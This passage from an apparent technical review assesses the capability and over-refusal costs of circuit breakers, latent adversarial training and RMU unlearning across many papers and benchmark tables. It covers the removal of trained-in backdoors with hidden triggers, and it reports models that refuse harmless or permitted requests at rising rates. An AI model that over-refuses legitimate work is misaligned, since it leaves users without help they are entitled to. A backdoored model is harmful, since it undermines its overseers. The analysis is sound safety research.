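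Both models scored lower on both capability tests, but the scores are too imprecise to show whether their reasoning got worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the Llama-based model fell from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent, a difference of one problem, and the Qwen-based model fell from 53.3 to 46.7 per cent, a difference of two. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, their scores fell by 3.0 and 2.0 points. The GPQA percentages are consistent with the 198-question version of the test, where the standard error of an unpaired difference is about 5 points and the minimum detectable difference is about 14.

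### Circuit breakers as a filter for off-topic requests

A different use of the method offers evidence about how far its effects spread. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses circuit-breaker training to try to build models that do one job and refuse everything else. For example, a shopping assistant would refuse to write code. The training uses off-topic requests in place of harmful text, and the permitted tasks as the retain set.

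Circuit breakers barely changed the model's performance on permitted tasks. The team gave Mistral a system prompt listing what it was allowed to do, then compared it with and without circuit-breaker training. On a group of classification and writing tasks, the quality score was 0.25 and the model wrongly refused 10 per cent of permitted requests in both cases. On mathematics and programming tasks, the score went from 0.15 to 0.14 with the training, and wrong refusals stayed at 16 per cent. This is the clearest evidence in any of the later papers that the retain loss preserves the model's behaviour on tasks in the retain set, including its existing faults.

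Circuit breakers worked less well in combination with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the mathematics and programming tasks had reduced wrong refusals to zero, but after circuit breakers were added, the model refused 26 per cent of the requests it was supposed to accept. This matters because a developer would normally add circuit breakers to a model that has already been through several rounds of training, and their effect can depend on that earlier training.

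The model trained for mathematics and programming refused 96 per cent of requests of kinds that appeared in neither training set, compared with 28 per cent for the system prompt alone. The model trained for classification and writing refused 79 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the prompt alone. Yunis and colleagues count this as success, because the models were supposed to refuse everything outside their permitted tasks. They also found that circuit breakers did relatively well when the training examples of requests to refuse came from only a few kinds of task, since the model also refused kinds it had never seen.

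The same tendency would be a defect in a safety method, because a general assistant constantly receives requests unlike anything in its training sets, and nearly all of them are harmless. The comparison is limited because the retain set here covered a handful of narrow tasks, while UltraChat covers a broad range of conversation, and because the rejected examples were everyday requests with no common theme of harm. Still, the result fits the over-refusal tests, where the model answered prompts resembling the retain set normally but often failed to answer unfamiliar ones.

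Yunis and colleagues also had more trouble tuning circuit breakers than supervised fine-tuning. The best layers to target differed between models, and performance depended heavily on the weight α and could "fluctuate wildly based on very small step-count difference". They recommend starting with simpler methods when varied examples of unwanted requests are available. This sensitivity may partly explain why different teams' circuit breakers refused different shares of harmless prompts. A developer who changes the model, the layers or the number of steps can't assume that the loss will stay below 1 per cent, and has to measure both capability and refusals again on the final weights.

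## Latent adversarial training: small reported costs and their baselines

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's activations, whereas ordinary adversarial training changes the prompt. Searching for a prompt that makes the model misbehave is slow because text comes in separate tokens. Activations are continuous, so the training program can directly calculate which small change would make the model misbehave most.

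Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues published the best-known version in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* in July 2024, a month after the circuit breakers paper. In their main experiment, R2D2, the prompt-based method that Zou and colleagues also used as a comparison, needed over 700 times as many passes through the model as LAT. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues report large gains in safety with "little to no tradeoff" in typical use. How well their results support this claim depends on whether one compares LAT with the original model or with the same training without LAT.

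### The inner and outer optimisation

Each training step has an inner and an outer part. In the inner part, the program holds the weights fixed and searches for a perturbation δ, a vector that it adds to the residual stream. The length of δ may not exceed ε, since a large enough perturbation would break any model. In the outer part, the program holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model answers well despite it.

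Untargeted and targeted LAT differ in which δ the inner part searches for. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the untargeted version, which searches for the δ that makes the desired answer as unlikely as possible. They designed it for failures that a developer hasn't yet seen, so it needs no examples of the bad behaviour. The targeted version also uses an example of the bad answer and searches for the δ that makes the model give it.

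Let x be a harmful request, c a refusal, r a harmful answer, and P(c | x, δ) the probability of the refusal when the perturbation is present. In Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted version, the inner part minimises

L_attack = −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ)),

and the outer part minimises

L_defence = −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ)).

The two losses are the same except that c and r are swapped. The team perturbed only the prompt's token positions, at four layers spaced roughly evenly through the model.

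In tests on Llama-3, untargeted LAT harmed general performance less than targeted LAT but more than plain refusal training. It also gave much weaker protection against some kinds of attack.

In the journal version of their paper, Casper et al. (2025) claim that LAT usually improves performance on clean data (ordinary inputs) "relative to AT", or ordinary adversarial training. But AT often lowers that performance itself, so LAT can do better than AT and still leave the model worse than it was before any safety training.

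### Two ways to protect ordinary behaviour

L_defence covers only harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would satisfy it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore add a second loss, calculated without any perturbation on UltraChat, which also served in the retain set for circuit breakers. They tried two forms of it:

L_benign = −log P(y | x) (interleaved fine-tuning),

L_benign = KL[ P_original ‖ P_new ] (KL penalty).

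Interleaved fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce UltraChat's answer y, even where the model would have written a better one. The KL penalty keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The team used interleaving for Llama-2 and the KL penalty for Llama-3, and found that the penalty generally preserved capabilities better. They suspect this is because a strong model gains little from copying UltraChat's answers.

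The retain loss for circuit breakers limits changes to activations, while the KL penalty limits changes to output probabilities, which are closer to what a user notices. Both directly limit changes only on the kinds of text in their training data.

### Results on Llama-3

Sheshadri and colleagues compared the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two retrained versions. One received only refusal training, which raises the probability of refusals to harmful requests and lowers that of harmful answers. The other also received LAT and a related method that perturbs the vectors entering the first layer. The errors in the table are standard errors across three training runs with different random seeds. The team used only the first question of each pair in MT-Bench.

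| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8 | 8.39 | 100.0 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 ± 0.0 | 8.36 ± 0.09 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Refusal training with LAT | 61.3 ± 0.9 | 8.29 ± 0.13 | 99.8 ± 0.0 |

Plain refusal training scored better than LAT on all three measures, as the team acknowledges, although it protected the model less well. The differences on MT-Bench are within the noise, and the share of harmless requests answered fell by one in 500. On MMLU, however, LAT lost 2.5 points, which is 3.9 per cent of the original score and means about 7 per cent more wrong answers. In Zou and colleagues' test, circuit breakers lowered the same model's score by 0.6 points. The added protection may justify LAT's larger loss, but "little to no tradeoff" is a generous description of it.

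The size of the loss is uncertain because the three LAT runs differed so much. Their standard error of 0.9 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. This is nearly three times what Madaan and colleagues found between models trained from scratch with different seeds, so brief retraining doesn't always produce less variation than full training. With only three runs, the 95 per cent range extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, rather than 1.96, so it spans a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.4. The loss is probably real, because MMLU scores also fell in most of the team's other LAT experiments. But a developer who trained one LAT model could easily find no loss, or a loss of 4 points.

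It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from LAT itself, because the Llama-3 experiment did not include a version with only the input-vector perturbations.

### Results on Llama-2

The Llama-2 experiment did include that version:

| Llama-2-7B-chat | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.33 | 97.6 |
| Refusal training | 6.32 ± 0.45 | 93.6 ± 3.5 |
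| R2D2 | 5.69 ± 0.29 | 93.8 ± 2.1 |
| Refusal training with input-vector perturbations | 6.22 ± 0.02 | 94.4 ± 2.8 |
| The same with LAT | 5.86 ± 0.07 | 96.2 ± 1.6 |

Adding LAT to the input-vector perturbations lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.36 points. It also seemed to raise the share of harmless requests answered, though the errors are larger than the change. On MMLU, LAT scored higher than R2D2 (44.1 per cent) and the input-vector version (44.8 per cent). The original model scored 46.4 per cent.

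LAT's MT-Bench score was 0.47 points, or 7 per cent, lower than the original model's, compared with a fall of 1 per cent on Llama-3. The 7 per cent fall is too large to be explained by differences between seeds, but it could still reflect MT-Bench's small set of questions. The KL penalty may explain why Llama-3's score fell less, but the two models differ in many other ways. A fair test would train one of them with each form of L_benign.

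### What the compliance test could miss

The last column in both tables comes from a test the team made. They asked GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, then counted refusals by matching phrases, as Zou and colleagues did on WildChat.

This method can miss a refusal in unusual words, such as an answer that changes the subject. It would also count many poor answers as compliance, such as two vague sentences where the model used to give a page, only a recommendation to see a professional, or nonsense. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a classifier of this type, which labels an answer as full compliance unless it begins with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) has a separate label for partial refusals, where the model provides some content but withholds most of the help, and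 counts them as over-refusals. MT-Bench would detect some weak answers, but its questions don't sound harmful, so it can't show whether answers get worse when a request sounds harmful.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which three human annotators mostly agreed with phrase matching on XSTest and OKTest. Phrase matching may work particularly well for LAT, because the refusals in Sheshadri and colleagues' training data came from Llama-2-7B-chat, whose stock phrases are easy to list. However, researchers who later studied refusal in a LAT model found keyword matching unreliable and read every answer themselves, though they were steering the model's activations, which can produce stranger answers than usual.

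The choice of requests is a bigger problem than how refusals are counted. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two AI judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99), but the measured rates depended heavily on the benchmark. The original Llama-3 refused none of Sheshadri and colleagues' harmless GPT-4 requests. It refused 2.2 per cent of ordinary WildChat requests in Zou and colleagues' test, and 4.2 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*. The GPT-4 requests may have imitated the phrasing of harmful ones, but Llama-3 was evidently less likely to refuse them than everyday requests.

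A test made up of easy requests can miss a large rise in refusals. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested safeguards for diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right. Two of the safeguards led to refusals on under 1 per cent of questions from ordinary science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points. Neither was a form of LAT, but the compliance test for LAT could have missed a similar rise.

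### Later tests of over-refusal

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their own targeted LAT models to compare with a rival method. They measured refusals on OR-Bench's harmless prompts and the average score on ARC, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. They also used AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers to 805 instructions, with the original model's score set at 50 per cent.

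| Model | OR-Bench refusals, original (%) | With LAT (%) | Three-test average, original (%) | With LAT (%) | AlpacaEval win rate with LAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.97 | 38.44 | 63.9 | 61.9 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.58 | 21.51 | 79.4 | 75.1 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 4.67 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 47.0 |

LAT appears to nearly quadruple refusals of borderline requests. On Llama-3, it raises the refusal rate to the level the released circuit-breaker model reached in its 2024 re-test. However, the original model refused 10 per cent of prompts in the LAT test and only 4 per cent in the circuit-breaker re-test.

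However, each existing method that Chen and colleagues tested multiplies the OR-Bench refusal rate by almost the same factor on all three models. For targeted LAT, the factor is 3.86 on Llama-3, 3.85 on Qwen and 3.86 on Mistral. The factors for the other three methods are 3.00, 3.24 and 2.75. Multiplying the original Qwen and Mistral rates by the Llama-3 factors reproduces all eight published figures for these four methods to two decimal places. Separate tests of three unrelated models would almost never agree so closely, so some of the figures look as if they were calculated from others. The table is best read as evidence about one model at most. The results for the team's own method don't follow the pattern.

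The capability scores show no such pattern and fell on all three models. With tests of this size, the unpaired standard error of the three-test average is roughly one point, so only Qwen's 4.3-point drop is clearly more than noise on its own. The AlpacaEval win rates are 1.4 to 2.1 standard errors below 50%. Since every score moved in the same direction, LAT probably did make these models slightly worse.

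Two further reasons for caution are that researchers have little incentive to tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, and that Chen and colleagues used 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench as training data. If the LAT models were also trained on these prompts, their over-refusal would probably be higher without them. If only the new method used them, the comparison between the two methods is unfair. Even the new method roughly doubled refusals on Llama-3, to 19.5 per cent.

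A rise in over-refusal would not be surprising. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe needless refusal as a frequent result of adversarial training. Like Lu and colleagues, they trace it to harmless requests whose activations resemble those of harmful ones. To reduce it, they use a small classifier at each layer while the model runs to detect activations that suggest a harmless but harmful-sounding request, then shift those activations towards those of plainly harmless requests. This adds a second intervention to correct a side effect of the first, and a developer would have to test the two together.

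### Backdoors and the choice of baseline

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour trained into a model and switched on by a secret phrase, the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors from a public competition, each of which would answer harmful requests when the prompt contained its trigger. They tried to remove the backdoors using direct preference optimisation (DPO), without knowing the triggers. DPO alone mostly failed, but adding LAT largely removed the backdoors from all five models.

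To check for side effects, the team used a second model, called a reward model, to score answers to prompts without the trigger. On one of the backdoored models, the average reward was 2.64 before any repair, 3.56 after DPO and 3.08 after DPO with LAT. The reward after DPO with LAT was therefore 0.44 higher than for the untreated model but 0.48 lower than after DPO alone. LAT also lowered the reward relative to DPO on two other models, by 0.06 and 0.21, and raised it by 0.05 on a fourth. The average loss across the four models is 0.17, about two standard errors.

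Both comparisons are legitimate, but they apply to different situations. A company with a backdoored model wants to know whether the whole repair leaves it better off, and here it clearly does. If a company already runs preference training, only the comparison with DPO shows what LAT would add. This second situation is more typical of a frontier developer, whose models have all had preference training or something like it.

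The rewards are a poor measure of capability because the reward model had learned to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, and might score a bland or evasive answer to an ordinary question highly. MMLU is more informative. The untreated model scored 46.4 per cent, and DPO without LAT left that almost unchanged. With LAT added, the five models scored between 45.7 and 46.0 per cent.

The team repeated the experiment with approximate triggers that outside testers had reconstructed. Four of the LAT models scored between 45.6 and 45.8, and the fifth scored 44.1. The paper reports a loss of less than one percentage point relative to DPO, but the fifth model lost 2.3 points, and the average loss with approximate triggers is 1.1. Each score comes from a single model, so the low result may be an unlucky run. LAT varied enough between seeds on Llama-3 that a developer should expect such runs occasionally.

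MMLU falls in all ten comparisons with DPO. The backdoored models are closely related, so the ten results are not independent, but a drop in every comparison is hard to attribute to chance.

### Unlearning Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. The existing method, Who's Harry Potter, trains a model on versions of the books with the names and other distinctive details replaced by generic ones. The team added a loss that pushes the model away from the original text, then added LAT with perturbations that made the original text more likely.

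| Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 46.3 ± 0.1 |
| With the added loss | 45.6 ± 0.3 |
| With the added loss and LAT | 43.9 ± 0.6 |

LAT made the model forget one series of novels more thoroughly, including when the questions were in Spanish or came with a summary of the books. The paper reports that LAT beat the other methods on every measure except MMLU, which was the experiment's only measure of general ability. The MMLU score with LAT was 2.8 points lower than the original model's and 1.7 points lower than after the same training without LAT. The 2.8-point drop is about an eighth of the original model's margin over random guessing.

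In a variant of the experiment, the team trained only small adapters and shaped the perturbations to match the directions in which activations naturally vary. LAT scored 44.0 per cent on MMLU, against 43.2 for the same training without it, which the team describe as a better trade-off. However, LAT's score was almost the same as in the main experiment. The comparison looks better mainly because the score without LAT fell from 45.6 to 43.2. The LAT-trained model still scored 2.7 points below the original model, and it also forgot less.

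### Tuning and model size

Sheshadri and colleagues write that LAT can be hard to configure because its results depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. Numerical errors could also disrupt training, and training became unstable when they tried to combine LAT with R2D2. In every experiment, they tried a range of perturbation limits before choosing one. If they consulted MMLU or MT-Bench while choosing, they may have picked limits that protected those scores, and the reported losses may be too small.

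Sheshadri and colleagues' models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues' had seven or eight billion. Their tests also provide little evidence about longer or harder tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues used no mathematics or programming test, and Chen and colleagues reported GSM8K only as part of an average. A developer applying LAT to a much larger reasoning model would need several training runs to measure the capability loss, because results can vary between runs by more than the loss itself.

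## Unlearning by misdirecting representations: intended loss and collateral loss

Unlearning deliberately makes a model less capable, but only in a narrow area. The developer removes knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, so that a user who gets past the model's refusals still learns nothing useful. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Zou and colleagues later adapted into circuit breakers.

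The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. They test knowledge close to the hazardous kind, because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers. The intended loss is a drop in the WMDP score, ideally to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. Collateral loss is any loss outside the targeted hazardous knowledge, such as a model forgetting how vaccines work.

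### The forget loss and the retain loss

Like circuit breakers, RMU trains on a hazardous set of text and a harmless one. For the hazardous set, Li and colleagues collected the biology papers behind their own questions and passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code, about offensive security. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With h for an activation in the original model and h′ for the same activation in the modified one, the two losses at a chosen layer are

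L_change = average of ‖h′ − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text,

L_keep = average of ‖h′ − h‖² over the tokens of the retain set,

and the training program minimises L_change + α · L_keep. Here u is a random vector of length 1, fixed before training starts, and c sets how long the target is.

The direction of u doesn't matter. In an earlier version of the method, called CUT, the team pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, but found that the effect came from making the activations longer, which makes it hard for later layers to process them. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this produces nonsense. If every token of a hazardous text has nearly the same activation c·u, the later layers no longer get usable information about what the text said. Their scores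 for possible next tokens become partly random, and the model writes with low confidence.

Two features of RMU should limit side effects. The training changes only the MLP weights in three neighbouring layers, and α, the coefficient on the retain loss, is large. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model built on Mistral 7B, α is 1,200, so a squared deviation on harmless text counts 1,200 times as much as one on hazardous text. Circuit-breaker training, by contrast, starts with no weight on the retain set.

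The retain set offers less protection to subjects close to the targets. Li and colleagues collected separate retain sets on biology and computing but did not use them, because RMU worked better with retain text unlike the hazardous text. Similar text tended to teach the model the removed knowledge again. The unused sets also had gaps. The team excluded papers that matched their hazardous keywords from the biology set, and they built the computing set by searching for topics such as databases, operating systems and web development, with no search term for security.

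### Deciding which knowledge to remove

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The first is general biology and computer security, which they want to keep. The second is expert virology and the skills that lead to finding software vulnerabilities, which they want to remove so that the third, building weapons, is out of reach. But hospital virologists need expert virology for legitimate work, and companies' security staff need to know how intruders work.

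The team acknowledge this problem, particularly for cybersecurity, where most knowledge serves both attack and defence. They think some biology knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack, and that a model can lose it with little harm to anyone. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would exceed the loss of general ability. They suggest that the developer keep the original model and offer it to approved professionals.

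That arrangement reduces the harm from the intended loss, but it helps much less with collateral loss, because a student with a question about measles is unlikely to apply for special access.

### Overall scores on three models

Li and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, all open chat models. All scores except MT-Bench are percentages.

| Test | Zephyr before | Zephyr with RMU | Yi before | Yi with RMU | Mixtral before | Mixtral with RMU |
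|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 63.7 | 31.2 | 75.3 | 30.7 | 74.8 | 34.0 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 29.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 |
| WMDP, chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 72.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 67.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.10 | 7.65 | 7.59 | 8.30 | 8.17 |

The intended loss is large and the overall loss is small. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's project summary page, describes MMLU accuracy as "nearly untouched", though the page is about CUT rather than RMU. That description would understate the loss for Yi, whose MMLU score fell by 2.0 points, or about 280 questions, which is 3.7 standard errors even without pairing. The MMLU scores of Zephyr and Mixtral fell by 1.7 and 2.0 standard errors. MT-Bench scores also fell for all three models, but with 80 questions none of these falls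 is clearly larger than noise.

RMU did far better than the three older unlearning methods the team tried on Zephyr, all of which lowered the model's MMLU score by between 7 and 17 points. This is a weak comparison, since two of the three were developed for image classification. One of them, SCRUB, left Zephyr with 51.2 per cent on MMLU and a score of 1.43 on MT-Bench, where the lowest possible rating is 1. A model can evidently lose almost all ability to hold a conversation while losing only 7 points on MMLU.

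### How an average hides the loss of a subject

Li and colleagues also report four of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, two for each target.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr before | Zephyr with RMU | Yi before | Yi with RMU | Mixtral before | Mixtral with RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 57.2 | 22.3 | 50.0 | 34.3 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
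| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

Zephyr and Yi did no better than random guessing on virology after RMU, and Yi's score for computer security fell by 38 points. The questions in both subjects are introductory and belong to the category the team wanted to preserve. The team writes that RMU "unlearns too much".

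The effect on the overall average depends on how many questions each subject has. The published scores fit 166 questions in virology, 144 in college biology and 100 in each of the two computing subjects. For example, 52.4 and 25.9 per cent are 87 and 43 correct answers out of 166. With Madaan and colleagues' total of 14,042 questions, the loss on Zephyr breaks down as follows:

| Zephyr-7B | Questions | Correct before | Correct with RMU | Questions lost | Effect on the MMLU average (points) |
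|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 87 | 43 | 44 | 0.31 |
| Computer security | 100 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 144 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 0.05 |
| College computer science | 100 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 0.01 |
| The other 53 subjects | 13,532 | about 7,858 | about 7,790 | about 68 | about 0.5 |
| All | 14,042 | about 8,158 | about 8,018 | about 140 | 1.0 |

Virology and computer security account for 1.9 per cent of the questions but almost half of the loss. If the evaluator averages the 57 subject scores instead of pooling the questions, the two subjects account for 0.8 of the 1.0-point loss. A reader who sees only the fall from 58.1 to 57.1 can't tell whether the model is slightly worse at everything or has lost its knowledge of virology.

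Forgetting everything about virology lowers the MMLU average by 0.3 points, which is too little to detect statistically. At Zephyr's accuracy, the minimum detectable difference is about 1.6 points without pairing, or about 0.5 points with pairing if 5 per cent of the answers change between right and wrong. Within the virology questions alone, however, the same 44 lost answers amount to about five standard errors.

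Testing subjects separately has the opposite weakness, because each has few questions. Li and colleagues conclude that RMU preserves college biology and college computer science. Without pairing, the smallest detectable difference for Zephyr is about 15 points in college biology and 20 in college computer science. College biology fell on all three models, by 4.9, 4.9 and 1.3 points, so a real loss of a few points is quite possible. A developer would need perhaps a thousand questions in each subject closely related to an unlearning target to determine whether the loss is real.

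Yi answered about 170 fewer questions correctly across the other 53 subjects, a drop of 1.3 points. Some of these subjects, such as clinical knowledge and medical genetics, are fairly close to the biology target, so this loss may also be uneven.

Measurements of the activations revealed little of these losses. Li and colleagues found that the length of Yi's activations on their unused biology and computing retain sets stayed roughly the same during RMU training. They take this as a sign that RMU preserves harmless knowledge. But those sets leave out the neighbouring topics where Yi lost the most, and an activation can change direction without changing length.

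### Unlearning law, physics and economics

The team then used RMU to make Zephyr unlearn ordinary school and university subjects, which shows how the collateral loss depends on the target. For each target, they chose one or two related subjects that the model was supposed to keep.

| Unlearned subject | Its score before | With RMU | Related subject to keep | Its score before | With RMU | MMLU before | With RMU |
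|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 | 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 | 29.2 | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 | 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 | 37.0 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 | 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 | 41.2 | 58.6 | 55.0 |

Unlearning international and professional law also removed about three quarters of the model's margin over random guessing in jurisprudence. Unlearning economics had a much smaller effect on econometrics, though the model's margin there was smaller to begin with. The overall MMLU scores include the unlearned subjects, so part of each drop is intended.

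Jurisprudence and professional law share most of their vocabulary, as do introductory and expert virology, but econometrics questions are largely about statistics. The loss caused by RMU may therefore spread mainly to subjects that use the same words as the target, which would also explain how RMU affects the harmless questions described below.

### AGIEval and the strength of unlearning

MMLU was probably a protected benchmark in Li and colleagues' work. They aimed to lower WMDP scores while maintaining MMLU and MT-Bench scores, and tried different layers, numbers of training steps and values of α. A test that was not used to choose these settings gives better evidence of collateral loss.

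Sheshadri and colleagues combined RMU with LAT on Zephyr-7B and tested the model on MMLU and AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams written for people, such as university and law-school admission tests. On AGIEval, the model scored 39.5 per cent before unlearning, 35.8 per cent after RMU and 33.7 per cent after RMU with LAT, with the last two scores averaged over three training runs each. The falls of 3.7 and 5.8 points are 9 and 15 per cent of the original score. Few AGIEval questions have anything to do with pathogens or hacking, so nearly all of the loss must be collateral.

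The damage looks smaller on MMLU. Adding LAT to RMU lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the AGIEval score by 2.1; the original model scored 59.9 on MMLU. For RMU alone, Li and colleagues measured a fall of 1.0 point in Zephyr's MMLU score, and Dang and colleagues measured 1.3. The fall on AGIEval is about three times as large. The three teams trained their own models, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is what one would expect if RMU's developers had tuned it to protect MMLU.

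The small error bars on the AGIEval figures, 0.2 points for RMU and 0.6 with LAT, understate the uncertainty because they cover only differences between training runs. Sheshadri and colleagues used 1,000 questions for each evaluation. If that was the total for AGIEval, the choice of questions gives each fall in score an unpaired standard error of about 2.2 points. The 3.7-point fall is then 1.7 standard errors and the 5.8-point fall is 2.7. A paired analysis would probably distinguish both falls clearly from sampling noise.

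Stronger unlearning also causes more collateral loss. When Dang and colleagues increased c, Zephyr's WMDP scores fell further, but so did its MMLU score. They also found that RMU with c = 6.5, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr, works only in the early layers, because activations in later layers are already longer than the target. Their version, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a fixed multiple of the original activation's length.

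| Zephyr-7B, tested by Dang and colleagues | WMDP, biosecurity (%) | WMDP, cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

They describe Adaptive RMU as keeping general performance high, but it lost 3.1 points on MMLU, compared with 1.3 for RMU. RMU had already brought both WMDP scores to within 4 points of random guessing. Adaptive RMU closed most of that gap but answered about 250 fewer MMLU questions correctly than RMU, which is a poor tradeoff unless the additional knowledge it removed is unusually dangerous.

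### Harmless questions that contain a targeted term

Standard tests of unlearning keep hazardous and harmless questions completely separate. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found this design in 82 per cent of them. They argue that it rewards a model for sorting questions into two groups that real questions often don't fit.

To test this, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes Covid and a term that occurs often in RMU's hazardous text. They removed questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. A question about contract law, for example, would now have one absurd option, which should make it easier.

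It did become easier for the original Zephyr, whose accuracy generally rose. The RMU model's overall accuracy fell by 28 per cent, which must mean percentage points, since the result was close to random guessing. Its accuracy in college biology fell by nearly 30. With LAT added, the model did worse than random guessing in every category the team reported. A single irrelevant term removed nearly all of the general knowledge that RMU had appeared to preserve on the ordinary MMLU test.

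This is close to a worst case, because Thaker and colleagues chose one term especially common in the hazardous text. *BLUR* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for overlapping questions, describes a broader version of the test that draws the replacement at random from a list of targeted terms and compares RMU with methods that train on the model's output.

| Method | MMLU (%) | MMLU with a targeted term (%) |
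|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.8 | 58.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| SCRUB | 59.6 | 60.2 |
| RMU | 61.0 | 49.7 |

RMU scores highest on the ordinary questions and lowest on the altered ones. Its score falls 11.3 points, which is less than half the drop Thaker and colleagues found but still far too large to be noise on a test of MMLU's size.

The comparison makes the other methods look somewhat better than they are. They make the model less likely to produce a targeted term, and so less likely to choose an answer option that contains one, which here is always a wrong option. This would not help a user whose harmless question contains a targeted term and requires a written answer.

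In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), researchers made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked it harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", which is also the name of a car and a tank. After unlearning with RMU, the model produced gibberish for all ten questions in which the word was capitalised. Although the sample is tiny, this result puts the true failure rate for such questions at 69 per cent or more, with 95 per cent confidence.

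Among the other methods, GradDiff trains the model away from its original answers, and its replies were badly degraded whether or not the word was capitalised. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", and strings of "No" appeared in six of the ten answers when the word was capitalised and two of the ten when it was lower-case. NPO did best, with hardly any gibberish, though the model twice brought up the disaster when the question was about something else.

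*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) explains these failures by comparing unlearning with a backdoor. During training, certain words recur in the text whose activations the model learns to misdirect. The model can satisfy the misdirection part of the loss by reacting to these words instead of to the subject. Each word then works like a backdoor trigger, and even one can disrupt the answer to a harmless question. Wikitext may contain too few harmless uses of these words to prevent this.

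The explanation fits the released circuit breakers' over-refusal of alarming but harmless requests. But after an ordinary refusal, a user at least knows that the model has declined, while an unlearned model may answer with nonsense or confidently choose a wrong option.

None of these tests measures how often the problem would occur in real use, which depends on the share of harmless requests that contain targeted terms. That share is probably tiny for a general assistant and large for one used in a hospital or an IT department. A developer could estimate it by searching a sample of past requests for the most frequent distinctive terms in the hazardous set, and could then compare how the original and unlearned models answer the matching requests.

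### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues also combined a question about a targeted subject with an ordinary one. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, some of whom a model is supposed to forget. In one prompt, they asked for the names of two authors, one to forget and one to remember. A model trained without any text about the first author makes up a wrong name for that author and gives the second author's name correctly.

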